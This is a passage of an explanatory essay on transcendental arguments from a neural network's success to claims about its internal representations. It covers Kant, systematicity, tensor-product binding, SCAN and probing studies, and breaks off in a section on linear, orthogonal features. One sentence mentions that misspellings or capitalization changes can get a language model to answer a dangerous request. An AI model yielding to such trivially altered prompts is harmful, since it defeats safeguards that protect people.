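# Transcendental arguments from a network's success to its internal representations

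## What a transcendental argument is, and how it is applied to networks

A transcendental argument starts from something that plainly happens, adds that it could not happen unless something else were true, and concludes that the other thing is true. The standard examples come from the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant, although according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transcendental Arguments* he rarely used the phrase and never in its present sense. Philosophers have mostly aimed these arguments at sceptics, such as someone who doubts that there is a world outside her mind or that other people have minds. The philosopher starts from a fact about the sceptic's own mental life that she will grant, for instance that her experiences come in an order, and argues that this could not be so unless what she doubts were true.

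The same form of argument now turns up in discussions of artificial neural networks, the trained computer systems behind most current AI. A network succeeds at some task. Somebody argues that nothing could succeed at that task without a certain internal structure, and concludes that the network has the structure, sometimes before anyone has looked inside. Written out, the argument has three lines:

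1. X is the case.
2. X is possible only if Y.
3. Therefore Y is the case.

When the argument is about a network, the first line is a success premise, a statement of what the network did, on which inputs, and how reliably. The second is a necessity premise, the claim that no system could have had that success without the structure Y. Y is usually a representation, meaning an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses because it carries that information.

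Most of the problems are in the second line, but the first needs more care than it usually gets. "The network can add" becomes a success premise only when someone specifies which numbers it was given, how many trials there were and how many mistakes it made.

### Kant's method and the study of minds

Kant argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that ordered experience requires synthesis, his term for combining separate representations into one. He illustrated this with counting, in a passage Andrew Brook quotes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s View of the Mind and Consciousness of Self*. Someone who forgot the earlier units as each new one came would never know that a total was building up. People do know this, so the mind must retain the earlier units and join them to the present one under a rule.

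David Hume held that the mind contains only perceptions, and that association links them without concepts supplied by the mind. His theory assumes less than Kant's, so Kant had to show that it was inadequate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Transcendental Arguments* (2009), Kant often treated a condition as necessary because it is the only possible explanation of the premise, which may be weaker than logical necessity. Anyone who argues this way is claiming that no other explanation is possible, and much of the later criticism targets that claim.

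For much of the twentieth century, English-speaking philosophers wanted Kant's arguments without his psychology. In his influential book *The Bounds of Sense* (1966), P. F. Strawson dismissed the mental machinery as belonging to an "imaginary subject of transcendental psychology". Allison (2012), in *On naturalizing Kant's transcendental psychology*, estimates that this dismissal prevailed for about 25 years and names Patricia Kitcher as a leader among those who overturned it. Kitcher (1990), in *Kant's transcendental psychology*, reads Kant as analysing the "task environment" of knowledge, asking what basic capacities a mind needs to get from certain data to certain generalisations. McCormick, in *Questions about Functionalism in Kant’s Philosophy of Mind*, quotes her suggestion that we think of syntheses as processes that realise mathematical functions from input states to an output state.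 Described this way, Kant's question applies almost unchanged to a machine.

In modern terms, Brook writes, the method is at heart inference to the best explanation. One postulates unobservable mental mechanisms to explain observable behaviour. He takes this to be the main method of experimental cognitive science today. He also concedes that Kant thought it gave him something more, knowledge that does not depend on experience. Kant wanted conclusions that nothing could displace, but a best explanation can be replaced by a better one.

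Dennett (1995) makes the link to machines explicit in *Cog as a Thought Experiment*, an essay addressed to a group of roboticists. He tells them that people who build simplified artificial agents are exploring the minimal conditions under which perception, action and intelligence can arise, and that these are versions of Kant's questions about the necessary conditions of experience. Traditional AI researchers asked such questions too, but Dennett thinks that people who build autonomous robots, unlike them, take advantage of Valentino Braitenberg's "law of uphill analysis and downhill synthesis", which says that it is much easier to work out what a machine will do from its construction than to work out its construction from what it does. Trained networks fit this law awkwardly because engineers choose the wiring and the training procedure, but the training procedure settles the details. The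 people who made a network therefore have much the same difficulty as anyone else in analysing it.

### Three inferences that look alike

Suppose a network correctly answers every addition problem anyone has tried on it, and three people conclude that it has learned to carry, as children do at school. They may have reached that conclusion in different ways.

The following is a transcendental argument: a system adds correctly only if it carries; this system adds correctly; therefore, it carries. The argument is valid, so if its premises are true, its conclusion must be true. Any doubt has to be about whether a system must carry to add correctly.

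Another argument is that any system that carries will add correctly, this one adds correctly, and therefore it carries. This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Everyone who caught the early train was in the office by nine, and Maria was in the office by nine, but she may have cycled. The fallacy is tempting in research on networks because its first premise is often true and easy to demonstrate. Somebody builds a small network with the structure and shows that it performs the task. This proves that the structure is sufficient for the task, but not that it is necessary.

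The last person reasons that carrying explains the success better than any other account, so the network probably carries. This is inference to the best explanation. It does not guarantee its conclusion, and its strength depends on how many rival accounts she considered and how good her reasons were for ranking them as she did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several recent philosophers think that transcendental arguments should always take this form, although it makes them less distinctive and less powerful. That loss seems acceptable in the study of networks, since most of science relies on inferences of this kind. Evidence that carrying is the best explanation still does not justify the claim that the network must carry.

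### Uniqueness, substitution and the meaning of "must"

In the late 1960s, the philosopher Stephan Körner attacked transcendental arguments as hopeless because he thought they could not show that the condition they favour is the only one possible. To show that a condition is necessary, one must rule out every alternative. Refuting one, as Kant tried to refute Hume's, still leaves the others, including some that nobody has imagined. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transcendental Arguments* similarly objects that if the necessity is not logical, it is unclear what could establish that the list of alternatives is complete.

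Computer chips illustrate this uniqueness objection. McCormick observes that an Intel chip, an AMD chip and a Macintosh chip can all run the same program, although they divide the work internally in very different ways. An analysis based only on inputs and outputs therefore can't determine how the work is divided. McCormick thinks Kant did claim that there is a single correct scheme of mental faculties, fixed by the nature of judgement itself, and that this is where he differs from the modern researchers who see him as a predecessor. If McCormick is right, Kitcher's way of applying Kant to machines gives up the part of Kant's view that would have answered Körner.

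A claim of necessity fails if there is even one possible alternative, whether or not that alternative exists. In a later book, Kitcher argued on Kant's behalf that anyone who makes a judgement from what she perceives must be aware of herself as the common subject of the perception and the judgement. In *Kant's Thinker*, a review of that book, Stang replies that one can at least conceive of a subject who grasps how her judgements support one another without thinking of them as hers. This is enough to return the burden of proof to Kitcher.

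A real case sometimes supplies the alternative that a transcendental argument rules out. Several philosophers have held that nobody could use perception to guide action without spatial awareness of their own body's position. Ian Waterman lost the function of the large sensory nerve fibres below his neck, and with it almost all sensation there. At first he could barely move without falling, but after training he walked again by watching his limbs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts his case as a plausible refutation of the claimed condition. One might reply that Waterman still had to find out where his legs were, and simply used sight to do it. This is a good reply, but it replaces the original claim with a much weaker one, that a walker needs information about limb position from some source, not necessarily bodily awareness.

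One reasonable answer to Körner is to weaken Y until it covers every known alternative. Another is to define a class of systems precisely enough for a mathematical proof to cover all of them, though the argument then holds only for that class. A researcher can also present Y as the best explanation, without claiming that it is necessary.

Barry Stroud raised a different objection in a 1968 article. He grants that some condition is necessary but disputes which one. Whenever a philosopher says that thought or language is possible only if some statement about the world is true, the sceptic can answer that it would be enough for people to believe the statement, or for things to look as if it were true. This is the substitution objection, in which a weaker condition replaces Y and explains X just as well. Schüz (2023), in *Rehabilitating Transcendental Arguments*, describes the dilemma that follows.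 To get from the belief back to the fact, the philosopher needs a further principle, roughly that there is no gap between how things are and how people must take them to be. But anyone who accepts such a principle has already answered the sceptic and does not need the transcendental argument.

Stroud accepted that one way of thinking may require another. He objected only to the step from how we think to how the world is, which he said would need a "bridge of necessity". Stern (2007), in *Transcendental Arguments*, finds this asymmetry unsupported. Claims of both kinds are about what is possible without what, and introspection settles neither, so he sees no reason why one kind should be easier to know than the other. Stern still recommends modest arguments, about how things must appear or what people must believe, but for a different reason. A sceptic who distrusts her eyes because they can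 err has equal cause to distrust her intuitions about what is possible. If the mere possibility of error is no reason for doubt, she can trust her eyes without a transcendental argument.

Schüz disputes that the objection applies to every transcendental argument. Stroud's conclusion that no such argument can work requires the substitution to be available in every case, and Schüz argues that Stroud can establish this only with a transcendental argument of his own about what objectivity is. That argument introduces a distinction between empirical truths and the truths that constitute the standard of objectivity. The substitution objection still works against attempts to derive empirical truths, but not against attempts to derive truths of the second kind.

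For networks, the gap between mind and world mostly drops out, because X and Y are both facts about the same machine. A gap between behaviour and mechanism remains, and the substitution objection fits it well. Perhaps the network only behaves as if it had the structure, at least on the inputs anyone has tried. Dennett opens his essay with an example from the roboticist Maja Mataric, who showed a video of her robots moving through the laboratory together and remarked that they were flocking, but that this was not what they thought they were doing. The robots did not represent the flock and had no need to, so anyone who inferred such a representation from their flocking would have been wrong.

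Schüz's defense doesn't help claims of this sort, because whether a machine contains a certain internal state is plainly an empirical question. The objection therefore has to be met case by case. Stern's worry about redundancy also applies, since a researcher who can examine a network's internals and measure them seems not to need an argument from its success. The argument is still useful, partly because it gives her something definite to look for and partly because it may cover networks that nobody has examined. The difference between having a structure and behaving as if one had it eventually shows up when the network receives unfamiliar inputs or someone alters its internals.

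In traditional transcendental arguments, "must" has to express a very strong necessity, because a sceptic about the external world will not accept a law of nature as a premise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the complaint that claims of such necessity seem to depend on a mysterious faculty of insight, since they rest neither on observation nor on the meanings of words. A related complaint is that people often judge a thing impossible because they cannot conceive of it, when they may only lack imagination. Someone who studies a network does not have to convince a sceptic, so she can use a weaker kind of necessity, as long as she specifies which.

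Some necessities about networks are logical. If a network contains no randomness and gives different answers to two inputs, its internal states for those inputs must differ somewhere, because identical states would have produced identical answers. Other necessities are physical, such as the fact that a device cannot store more than its memory holds. The most common kind, and the one people most often leave unstated, is relative to an architecture and a training method. It holds that networks with that architecture, trained by that method, reliably develop some structure Y. Since this is a claim about what training tends to find, we can test it by training many networks and checking whether they develop Y. A single hand-built network that does the task without Y would not refute this claim, though it would refute the claim that every possible network needs Y.

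### Networks, probes and interventions

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable parts. The input, such as a picture, a sentence or a sum, enters as a list of numbers. The first layer multiplies those numbers by stored values called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed operation, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. This produces a new list of numbers, called activations, which goes to the next layer. At the end, a readout, often just one more round of multiplying and adding, turns activations into an answer. During training, a program compares the network's answers with the correct ones and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this perhaps billions of times. Nobody writes a rule for the task into the network, so any rule it comes to follow is a result of training.

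A researcher has an advantage over Kant because she can record every activation while the network works, but the recording is a long list of unlabelled numbers. To find out what information the activations contain, she can train a probe, a small model that predicts a chosen fact from them, such as whether an addition problem involves a carry out of the units column. She runs the network on several thousand problems, records the activations and the correct label for each, fits the probe to most of them and tests it on the rest. Of the 100 possible pairs of units digits, 45 produce a carry, so a probe that always predicts "no carry" will score 55%. A score near 100% means that the activations contain the information.

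However, the information about the carry may already have been in the input. Two digits produce a carry if their sum is at least ten, and even a very simple probe can check this from the raw digits. A high score might therefore reflect arithmetic done by the probe rather than by the network. Sensible experimenters keep their probes simple and compare the results with those of the same probe on the raw input or on an untrained network.

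In an intervention, the researcher changes some activations while the network is working, rather than only reading them, and checks what happens to the answer. If those activations serve as the network's record of a carry, changing them from "carry" to "no carry" should alter the answer as the missing carry would. For 27 + 38, the network should output 55 instead of 65. The prediction needs to be this specific because an intervention that turns the answer into nonsense shows only that the researcher has damaged something. An unchanged answer is ambiguous too, since the network may ignore those activations or keep a second copy of the carry elsewhere.

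### What success at addition proves

A network that adds two single digits perfectly could be using a table of the sums for all 100 pairs. A child who had memorized that table would score as well as one who understood addition. The network's perfect score therefore doesn't show whether it uses rules to add.

With ten-digit numbers, however, there are 10^20 possible pairs, since each number can take 10^10 values if we count leading zeros. Even if a network with a trillion weights could store one answer in each weight, it would cover only one pair in a hundred million. A training set of a billion sums would contain one pair in a hundred billion. So if the network gets nearly all pairs right, it must be using some regularity that holds across pairs it was not trained on, rather than looking up whole answers. This conclusion depends on the network's size, because a large enough table could in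 principle hold every answer, but for a network of this size it is about as firm as such arguments get.

Nobody can test all 10^20 pairs, so the success premise rests on a sample. If a network were wrong on one pair in a thousand, it would answer 10,000 random problems without a mistake only about once in 22,000 attempts. A network that passes this test therefore almost certainly has a lower error rate on random pairs. But long chains of carries are rare in random pairs, so the test can miss a system that ignores any carry that started more than five columns to the right of the digit it is working out. Such a system errs on only about two random pairs in 100,000 and would pass the test roughly four times in five. It fails on 9,999,999,999 + 1, because the rule it follows is not quite addition.

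Even if a harder test excludes that system as well, many exact methods remain. The network might go column by column from the right, as children do. It might split each number into five two-digit blocks, look up the sum of each pair of blocks in a table of 10,000 entries, and pass a carry from block to block, which would make lookup one part of the method. Or it might add without carrying between columns at all. Every sum of two ten-digit numbers is below 2 × 10^10. The first eleven prime numbers, from 2 to 31, multiply to about 2 × 10^11, and by the Chinese remainder theorem any number below that product is fixed by its remainders on division by each of those primes. A system could therefore add the remainders separately for each prime and convert the result back to ordinary digits at the end. This would seem strange to anyone who learned arithmetic on paper, but training may not favor the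 methods people find natural. Perfect success rules out a table of whole answers, but it doesn't show which of these methods the network uses.

What we can conclude about the carry depends on what we mean by saying that a successful network "has" it. We could mean at least four things, and these claims differ a good deal in strength.

The weakest claim is that the behaviour determines the information. In 27 + 38 = 65, the tens digits add up to 5 but the answer shows 6, so anyone with the problem and the correct answer can work out that a 1 was carried from the ones column. This claim follows from the success premise by arithmetic. It holds for every correct adder, however it works inside, including the giant table, so we learn almost nothing about the network from it.

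A stronger claim is that a simple probe can recover the information from the activations at some point between input and answer. Success alone does not establish this for the carry between columns, because a network could use the method of remainders, whose intermediate states need not contain the carry in any simple form. A probe can establish it for a particular network, though the probe might succeed only because the carry can be recovered from the raw digits.

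A still stronger claim is that the network uses the information. A state might track the carry perfectly and have no influence on the answer. Evidence for this claim has to come from interventions, such as the one that should change the answer from 65 to 55. By the definition given at the start, a network represents the carry only if it uses this information, so an argument that goes directly from success to representation skips two weaker conclusions.

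The strongest claim is that the network stores the information in a particular format. One network might represent the carry with a single activation that is high when there is a carry and low when there isn't. Another might spread the carry over hundreds of activations that also have other uses, so that only a certain weighted sum of them reveals it. Both networks could pass every behavioural test and respond in the same way to the corresponding interventions. An argument from success to a particular format would have to show that the other formats could not have supported the success, or that the training method would not have produced them. The task of ordinary addition gives no reason to believe either.

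## From systematic thought to a language of thought

An adder's perfect score doesn't show what format it uses to represent the carry. The best-known argument from success to representation, however, does conclude that representations have a particular format. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that human thinking has systematicity, and that only one kind of representation explains it. On their view, a thought is made of parts arranged by something like a grammar, as a sentence is made of words. Philosophers call this hypothesis the language of thought.

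Fodor, a philosopher, and Pylyshyn, a psychologist, argued against connectionism, the proposal that the mind is a neural network. They allowed that the brain might be a neural network, but they thought the mind was not one at what they called the cognitive level, where a system's states stand for things in the world.

### The argument of 1988

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can think that Mary loves John, and thoughts in general come in families like this.
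2. That is no accident, so something about how minds represent things has to explain it.
3. The only explanation is that the two thoughts share their parts and differ in how the parts are arranged.
4. Therefore minds have representations with reusable parts.

Someone who learned a language from an enormous phrase book could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because they could learn any entry without the rest. Native speakers are never in this position, which is what it means to call their ability systematic. Fodor and Pylyshyn say that vocabulary is different, since a person can know the word "cat" and have no idea what to call a deciduous conifer.

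Fodor and Pylyshyn extend systematicity from language to thought by assuming that understanding a sentence involves thinking the thought it expresses. They expect animal thought to be systematic too. They think it would be odd if an animal could learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but could never learn the reverse. They admit that this is an empirical question but say they are prepared to bet on it. They also expect reasoning to be systematic, so that nobody can infer P from "P and Q and R" while being unable to infer it from "P and Q".

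An older argument started from productivity, the ability to produce and understand an unlimited number of sentences. Nobody actually does this, so the argument relies on the assumption that people could in principle if memory and time allowed. Connectionists did not accept that assumption. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, two leading connectionists, pointed out that people struggle with sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Systematicity suits Fodor and Pylyshyn better because they can reach the same conclusion from facts about a few short sentences.

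The argument depends most on the claim that shared parts are the only explanation, and this claim gets the least support. Fodor and Pylyshyn do show that shared parts would explain systematicity. They also refute one rival, in a footnote. Suppose a network represents the thought that John loves Mary by switching on three features, which we can label John-as-lover, loving, and Mary-as-beloved. If each feature is an atom, then John-as-lover is no more related to John-as-beloved than to any other feature. A system could have one without the other, so its ability to think both that John loves Mary and that Mary loves John would be unexplained. This is a good objection to that network, but their only support for the claim that no other explanation exists is a parenthetical remark that "there don't seem to be any others on offer", which leaves them open to the uniqueness objection.

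Connectionists therefore face a dilemma. If a network has no representations with reusable parts, it cannot explain why thought is systematic, so it fails as a theory of the mind. If it has them, it implements a language of thought on a particular sort of hardware, so it offers psychology no alternative to one. The later paper *Systematicity redux* challenges connectionists to explain systematicity without implementing a language of thought.

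### Is thought systematic, and is it an accident?

The philosopher Kent Johnson disputes that language and thought are systematic in the sense the argument requires. Counterexamples are easy to find. "John weighs eighty kilos" is an English sentence, but "eighty kilos weighs John" is not. English speakers say "the child is asleep" but not "the asleep child". Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves treat idioms as exceptions, since knowing the words "kicked" and "bucket" doesn't help much in understanding "the man kicked the bucket".

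A defender can say that "John" and "eighty kilos" are phrases of different types, and that only phrases of the same type can trade places. This is fair as long as there is some other way to tell which phrases share a type. If the test is whether they can trade places, the claim is trivially true. Linguists have independent tests for phrases, but it is less clear how to test the parts of thoughts, since most of our evidence about what people can think comes from the sentences they understand. The example of John and Mary still holds, as do many others like it, and the argument can probably rely on those alone, but they don't justify saying that thought is entirely systematic.

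The claim that systematicity is no accident seems safe for people. A trained network's systematicity might also be no accident, but the training text could explain it instead of the format of the network's representations. If the text mentions John as a lover and as a beloved hundreds of times each, the network might acquire two unrelated features for John, as in the footnote, and still pass every test about him. Distinguishing these explanations requires testing the network on a word that appeared in only one role in its training text.

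### Are parts enough?

The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa argues that a classical architecture does not guarantee systematicity without further assumptions. ("Classical" here means operating on structured symbols, as an ordinary computer program does.) For example, suppose a grammar forms sentences from a subject, a verb and an object, but its only subject is "John", its only verb is "loves" and its only object is "Mary". This grammar builds "John loves Mary" from separate parts, but it cannot produce "Mary loves John".

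Fodor and Pylyshyn avoid this result by assuming that "John" and "the girl" in their example "John loves the girl" are both noun phrases, and that a noun phrase can appear on either side of the verb. That is surely true of English, and they cite Steven Pinker's evidence that children never go through a stage of using different kinds of noun phrase for subjects and objects. But this is a further fact about people, which doesn't follow from their representations having parts. If the classical theorist may assume that every name can fill either place, the connectionist may presumably assume something similar about her network. The argument then gives much less reason to prefer one theory to the other.

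### Binding John to his role

Smolensky's *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990) gives a general method for building a network with reusable parts. The method treats a structure as a set of fillers, such as John and Mary, each of which occupies a role, such as agent (the one who loves) or patient (the one who is loved).

Suppose a network stores each word as a vector (a list of numbers), with John as (2, 1), loves as (3, 2) and Mary as (1, 3). A simple way to store a sentence is to add its word vectors, but this gives (6, 6) for both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", because addition ignores order.

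Smolensky's method also gives each role a vector, such as (1, 1, 0) for the agent, (1, −1, 0) for the patient and (0, 0, 1) for the verb. We bind a filler to its role by multiplying every number in the filler by every number in the role. The result is a grid, called a tensor product, with a row for each number in the filler and a column for each number in the role. Adding the three grids gives the representation of the sentence.

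| | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| John as agent | 2, 2, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| loves as verb | 0, 0, 3 | 0, 0, 2 |
| Mary as patient | 1, −1, 0 | 3, −3, 0 |
| "John loves Mary" (sum) | 3, 1, 3 | 4, −2, 2 |

The same procedure for "Mary loves John" gives a top row of 3, −1, 3 and a bottom row of 4, 2, 2, so the grids now differ.

We can also recover the words from the grid. To find the agent, we multiply each row by the agent's vector, number by number, and add up the results. The top row gives 3 + 1 + 0 = 4 and the bottom row gives 4 − 2 + 0 = 2. We then divide both by 2, the sum of the squares of the numbers in the agent's vector, and get (2, 1), which is John. Doing the same with the patient's vector gives 3 − 1 = 2 and 4 + 2 = 6, or (1, 3) after halving, which is Mary. The recovery is exact because the two role vectors are at right angles. If they were the same, we couldn't tell who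 loves whom, as happened with plain addition.

The layers of a network already multiply and add, so a network can easily carry out this recovery. Any filler can also be combined with any role. Mary as an agent doesn't need a separate atom, because the vector for Mary and the vector for the agent role already determine one.

### Must the parts be there?

Neither John's (2, 1) nor Mary's (1, 3) is a column of the finished grid, because the two are mixed together across the first two columns. The verb does appear intact in the last column, but only because its role happened to get a column to itself. In a written sentence, by contrast, the word "John" itself is on the page.

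Fodor and McLaughlin, in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published in 1990), thought this difference was fatal. Aydede's *Language of Thought* (1997) quotes their definition: one expression is a classical constituent of another only if it occurs whenever the other does. John's vector fails that test. They held that a tensor product may represent a sentence's structure without having it. Their deeper worry was that if John's vector does not occur, it cannot affect what happens next, so no process in the network can be sensitive to John's place in the thought.

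The grid suggests an answer to the worry about causes. Flipping the sign of every number in the middle column of "John loves Mary" gives exactly the grid for "Mary loves John". This works whoever the two people are, because flipping that column turns the agent's vector into the patient's and vice versa. The operation therefore swaps lover and beloved in any such thought without ever extracting either person. It responds to the structure of the representation, although the parts are not literally present.

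Fodor and McLaughlin could reply that somebody chose those role vectors carefully and that networks as such don't require them. That is true, but classical systems as such don't require a grammar that lets Mary be a subject either. Fodor and McLaughlin also held that only literal parts could have the needed effects, but according to Aydede, they supported this view with little more than a rhetorical "how else". He leaves open whether it is true. David Chalmers had claimed to show by experiment that a network can process implicit structure directly, though Aydede saw serious technical difficulties with this work. Fodor (1997) argued in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* that Smolensky's solution still did not work.

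Tim van Gelder thought connectionists could escape the dilemma by using implicit structure, because he took classical theories to be committed to representations with literal parts, whereas networks can compose representations in another way. Aydede disagrees. Fodor and Pylyshyn defined a classical system by two conditions: its representations have a combinatorial syntax and semantics, and its processes are sensitive to this syntax. Neither condition restricts how the parts are stored, so a network that meets both has a language of thought, in an unfamiliar and possibly exciting form. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* maintains that the argument from systematicity to a language of thought fails, but that the networks Smolensky, van Gelder and Chalmers put forward as counterexamples do not refute its conclusion.

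Aydede's reading seems better for inferring representations from a network's success. The known alternatives make a claim about literal parts hard to defend, and systematicity gives no reason to believe it. A claim about reusable structure, explicit or not, is easier to defend, but much less follows from it about what one would find inside the network.

### Testing networks on new combinations

Until about 2017, both sides argued mostly about small networks. That year, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni's *Generalization without systematicity* introduced SCAN, a set of artificial commands that serves as a benchmark for systematicity. A network reads a command in simplified English and has to write out the matching actions, so "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, which read a sequence one word at a time and carry a state from each word to the next.

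The results depended on how Lake and Baroni divided the commands between training and testing. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) summarises three versions. The networks were almost perfect when the commands were divided at random. They did very badly when the test required longer action sequences than any in training, and when a word appeared in training only by itself. In that last version, "walk", "run" and "look" appear in all sorts of training commands, but "jump" appears only as a complete command, and the test combines "jump" with other words. People find this kind of generalisation trivial. Someone who learns that "dax" is a verb can say "dax twice and then dax again" before learning what it means.

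So it would have been a mistake to infer reusable parts from the networks' near-perfect success. Anyone who saw only the results on the random division might well have concluded that the networks had a general notion of doing something twice.

It is less clear what the failures establish. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) attributes them to biases in the training set that the networks memorised. In that set, "jump" always appears alone. The data would therefore support the conclusion that "jump" never combines with other words, so the failure may reflect what the network learned to expect more than what it can represent. The paper also reports that a recurrent architecture that separates syntax from semantics does substantially better.

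Other follow-ups made the results even harder to interpret. In *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), Lake, Baroni and João Loula criticised the original tests and asked networks to recombine words they already knew well, for instance to work out "jump around right" from other uses of "jump", "around" and "right". The networks generalised considerably more, but the three still concluded that these networks did not learn compositionally. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a response to SCAN, argues that the benchmark does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. Convolutional networks, which scan a sequence through a sliding window, did better than recurrent ones, but *Compositionality decomposed* reports that their errors were not systematic, which suggests that they had not fully mastered any of the rules.

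Five years later, Lake and Baroni (2023) reported a success in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They kept a standard architecture but changed the training. In meta-learning, a network practises on a long series of small learning problems instead of one big one. An invented word may mean different things in different problems, so memorising its meaning is useless. The network has to learn how to pick up a word from a few examples and combine it with others. Lake and Baroni compared seven models with people, and only the meta-learning network was both systematic and flexible enough to resemble human learners. The symbolic models were perfectly systematic but too rigid, and ordinary networks were flexible but unsystematic.

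They present this as meeting Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, and it does refute the popular version, that standard networks cannot be systematic. But the original challenge was to be systematic without implementing a language of thought. Comparing behaviour cannot show that the network met that condition, because a network that had developed a symbol system during training might have scored just as well.

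The comparison also affects the premise about people. The perfectly systematic models did worse because people are not perfectly systematic. People take shortcuts, and a model that never does predicts their answers poorly. If human systematicity is only approximate, an explanation that makes systematicity necessary predicts more of it than people show.

### Symbols in current networks

*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to large language models. People's ability to combine ideas, produce novel sentences and learn quickly has long been the main evidence that human minds run on symbols. Modern networks do all of this to a comparable degree, judged by the standards we apply to people. These abilities are therefore poor evidence that human minds use symbols in a way networks do not.

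Griffiths and colleagues offer some informal evidence, such as a picture of a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square, and some quantitative evidence. About 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an early language model, had a syntactic structure found nowhere in its training set, and its novel sentences were mostly grammatical. Griffiths and colleagues concede that a gap remains. Misspellings or changes in capitalization can get a language model to answer a dangerous request, which looks more like relying on a phrase book than knowing a grammar. They also concede that new architectures alone did not solve the problem. They credit scale and meta-learning, and note that the networks learned from data produced by symbolic systems. They suggest that symbols describe the problem that minds and networks have to solve, but that the mechanism that solves it is less tidy.

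How far this undermines Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument depends on what is inside the networks. If a network manages all this without reusable parts, then such parts are not the only explanation of systematicity, and the argument fails. If the network has developed reusable parts, it is an instance of their theory. Griffiths and colleagues call for more work on the mechanisms and expect the answer to lie somewhere between implementing symbols and doing without them. Someone could respond to the same successes either by giving up the premise that systematicity requires reusable parts or by keeping it and concluding that the network has them.

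One of the five, Thomas McCoy, has since examined networks' internal representations with other colleagues, so this is not an independent reply. One of those colleagues, Smolensky, invented the structure they were looking for. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) begins with small networks that reverse a list of up to six letters. One half of the network compresses the list into a single vector, and the other half produces the answer from that vector. All ten copies scored 100% on lists that were not in their training data. The second half receives only the vector, so the vector must encode which letters occurred and where, but we can't tell from the score how it does so.

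To find out, they fitted tensor products to the vectors, replaced the real vectors with the fitted ones and ran the second half of the network on them. When the roles recorded each letter's position from both ends of the list, the output was correct at least 99.98% of the time in every copy of the network. The substitution worked badly when the roles counted only from the left, and it failed when every letter had the same role, which ignores order. They then extended the test to copying and interleaving lists and to four architectures. Position from both ends gave average scores above 99% in eleven of the twelve combinations and 97.3% in the other. A scheme that identified each letter by its neighbours did worse even though it had 729 roles instead of 21, so a good fit doesn't come just from having more numbers to adjust.

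McCoy and colleagues then analysed seven language models. After a sentence such as "The spy helped the poet", a newly trained network could reconstruct the sentence from a model's activations at the full stop, and it did so correctly every time when those activations were replaced with tensor-product approximations. With more complicated sentences, roles based on word order worked much better than roles based on grammar. This is a problem for anyone hoping to find a language of thought in these models, because a word's distance from the ends of a sentence is not a grammatical constituent. The experiment also doesn't show that the language models use the structure, because a separate network reconstructed the sentences. To test whether they do, McCoy and colleagues replaced the activations of one model, GPT-OSS, with tensor-product approximations while it did arithmetic, syllogisms, code and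 grammatical transformations, and they report that its behaviour stayed largely the same. They also moved "clever" from the subject's role to the object's in the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", and the network then behaved as if the lawyer had been the clever one.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's footnote offers a sceptical reading of these fits. A sum of unrelated atoms, one for each word in each role, would satisfy many of the same equations as a sum of tensor products. The two differ when a word appears in a new role. If "scientist" as subject has its own atom, the representations of "scientist" in other roles won't help predict it. McCoy and colleagues fitted their model to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and the model still correctly handled sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. The network's representation of the new pair was therefore predictable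 from the word and the role, as it would be if both were reusable. The language model had no doubt already read many sentences with "scientist" as subject, so this result concerns the format of its representations, not its ability to generalise.

McCoy and colleagues claim only that the networks' vectors end up with approximately the structure of tensor products, not that the networks compute them. They chose the candidate roles themselves and tested whether some set of roles fits, without trying to find the simplest. Even so, their results, which come from replacing and editing activations, are better evidence for symbols in a network than any score on a task. They trained the small networks ten times for each task and architecture, so for those networks the results also support the modest claim that training tends to produce this structure.

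Success alone supports a narrower conclusion, that something the network learned about "jump" or "John" in one setting must carry over to another. A network that reliably handles combinations absent from its training can't be looking up whole sentences or relying on unrelated atoms that it never had occasion to learn. This argument depends on knowing which combinations were new, which is easy to arrange with SCAN and very hard with a model trained on trillions of words. Success doesn't show that what carries over is literally present as a part, that it corresponds to a unit of grammar, or that the network binds it to roles in Smolensky's way. Inferring a particular format from success on new combinations requires further assumptions, such as those behind a recent theorem about linear, orthogonal features.

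## From recognising new combinations to linear, orthogonal features

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, argue that image models need a particular format for their internal representations, and offer a proof. They start from the fact that a model's training pictures cover only a small share of the combinations of concepts it will meet. For example, there are many more photos of cats on people than of people on cats, but we expect the model to recognise the person in both. They ask what the model's internal vectors must be like if it can recognise familiar concepts in every combination.

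They answer that the vector for a picture has to be a sum with one term per concept, so that a red square gets a vector for red plus a vector for square. The concepts also have to be orthogonal, meaning that the step from blue to red is at right angles to the step from circle to square. If this is right, we could learn a good deal about the inside of a network from its answers alone.

### What the model has to do

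These models have an encoder, which turns a picture into a vector, and a linear readout, which scores each concept by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector and adding a constant. A positive score might mean red and a negative one blue. CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, works much like this. Its text encoder turns the phrase "a photo of a cat" into a vector whose numbers are the weights for recognising cats.

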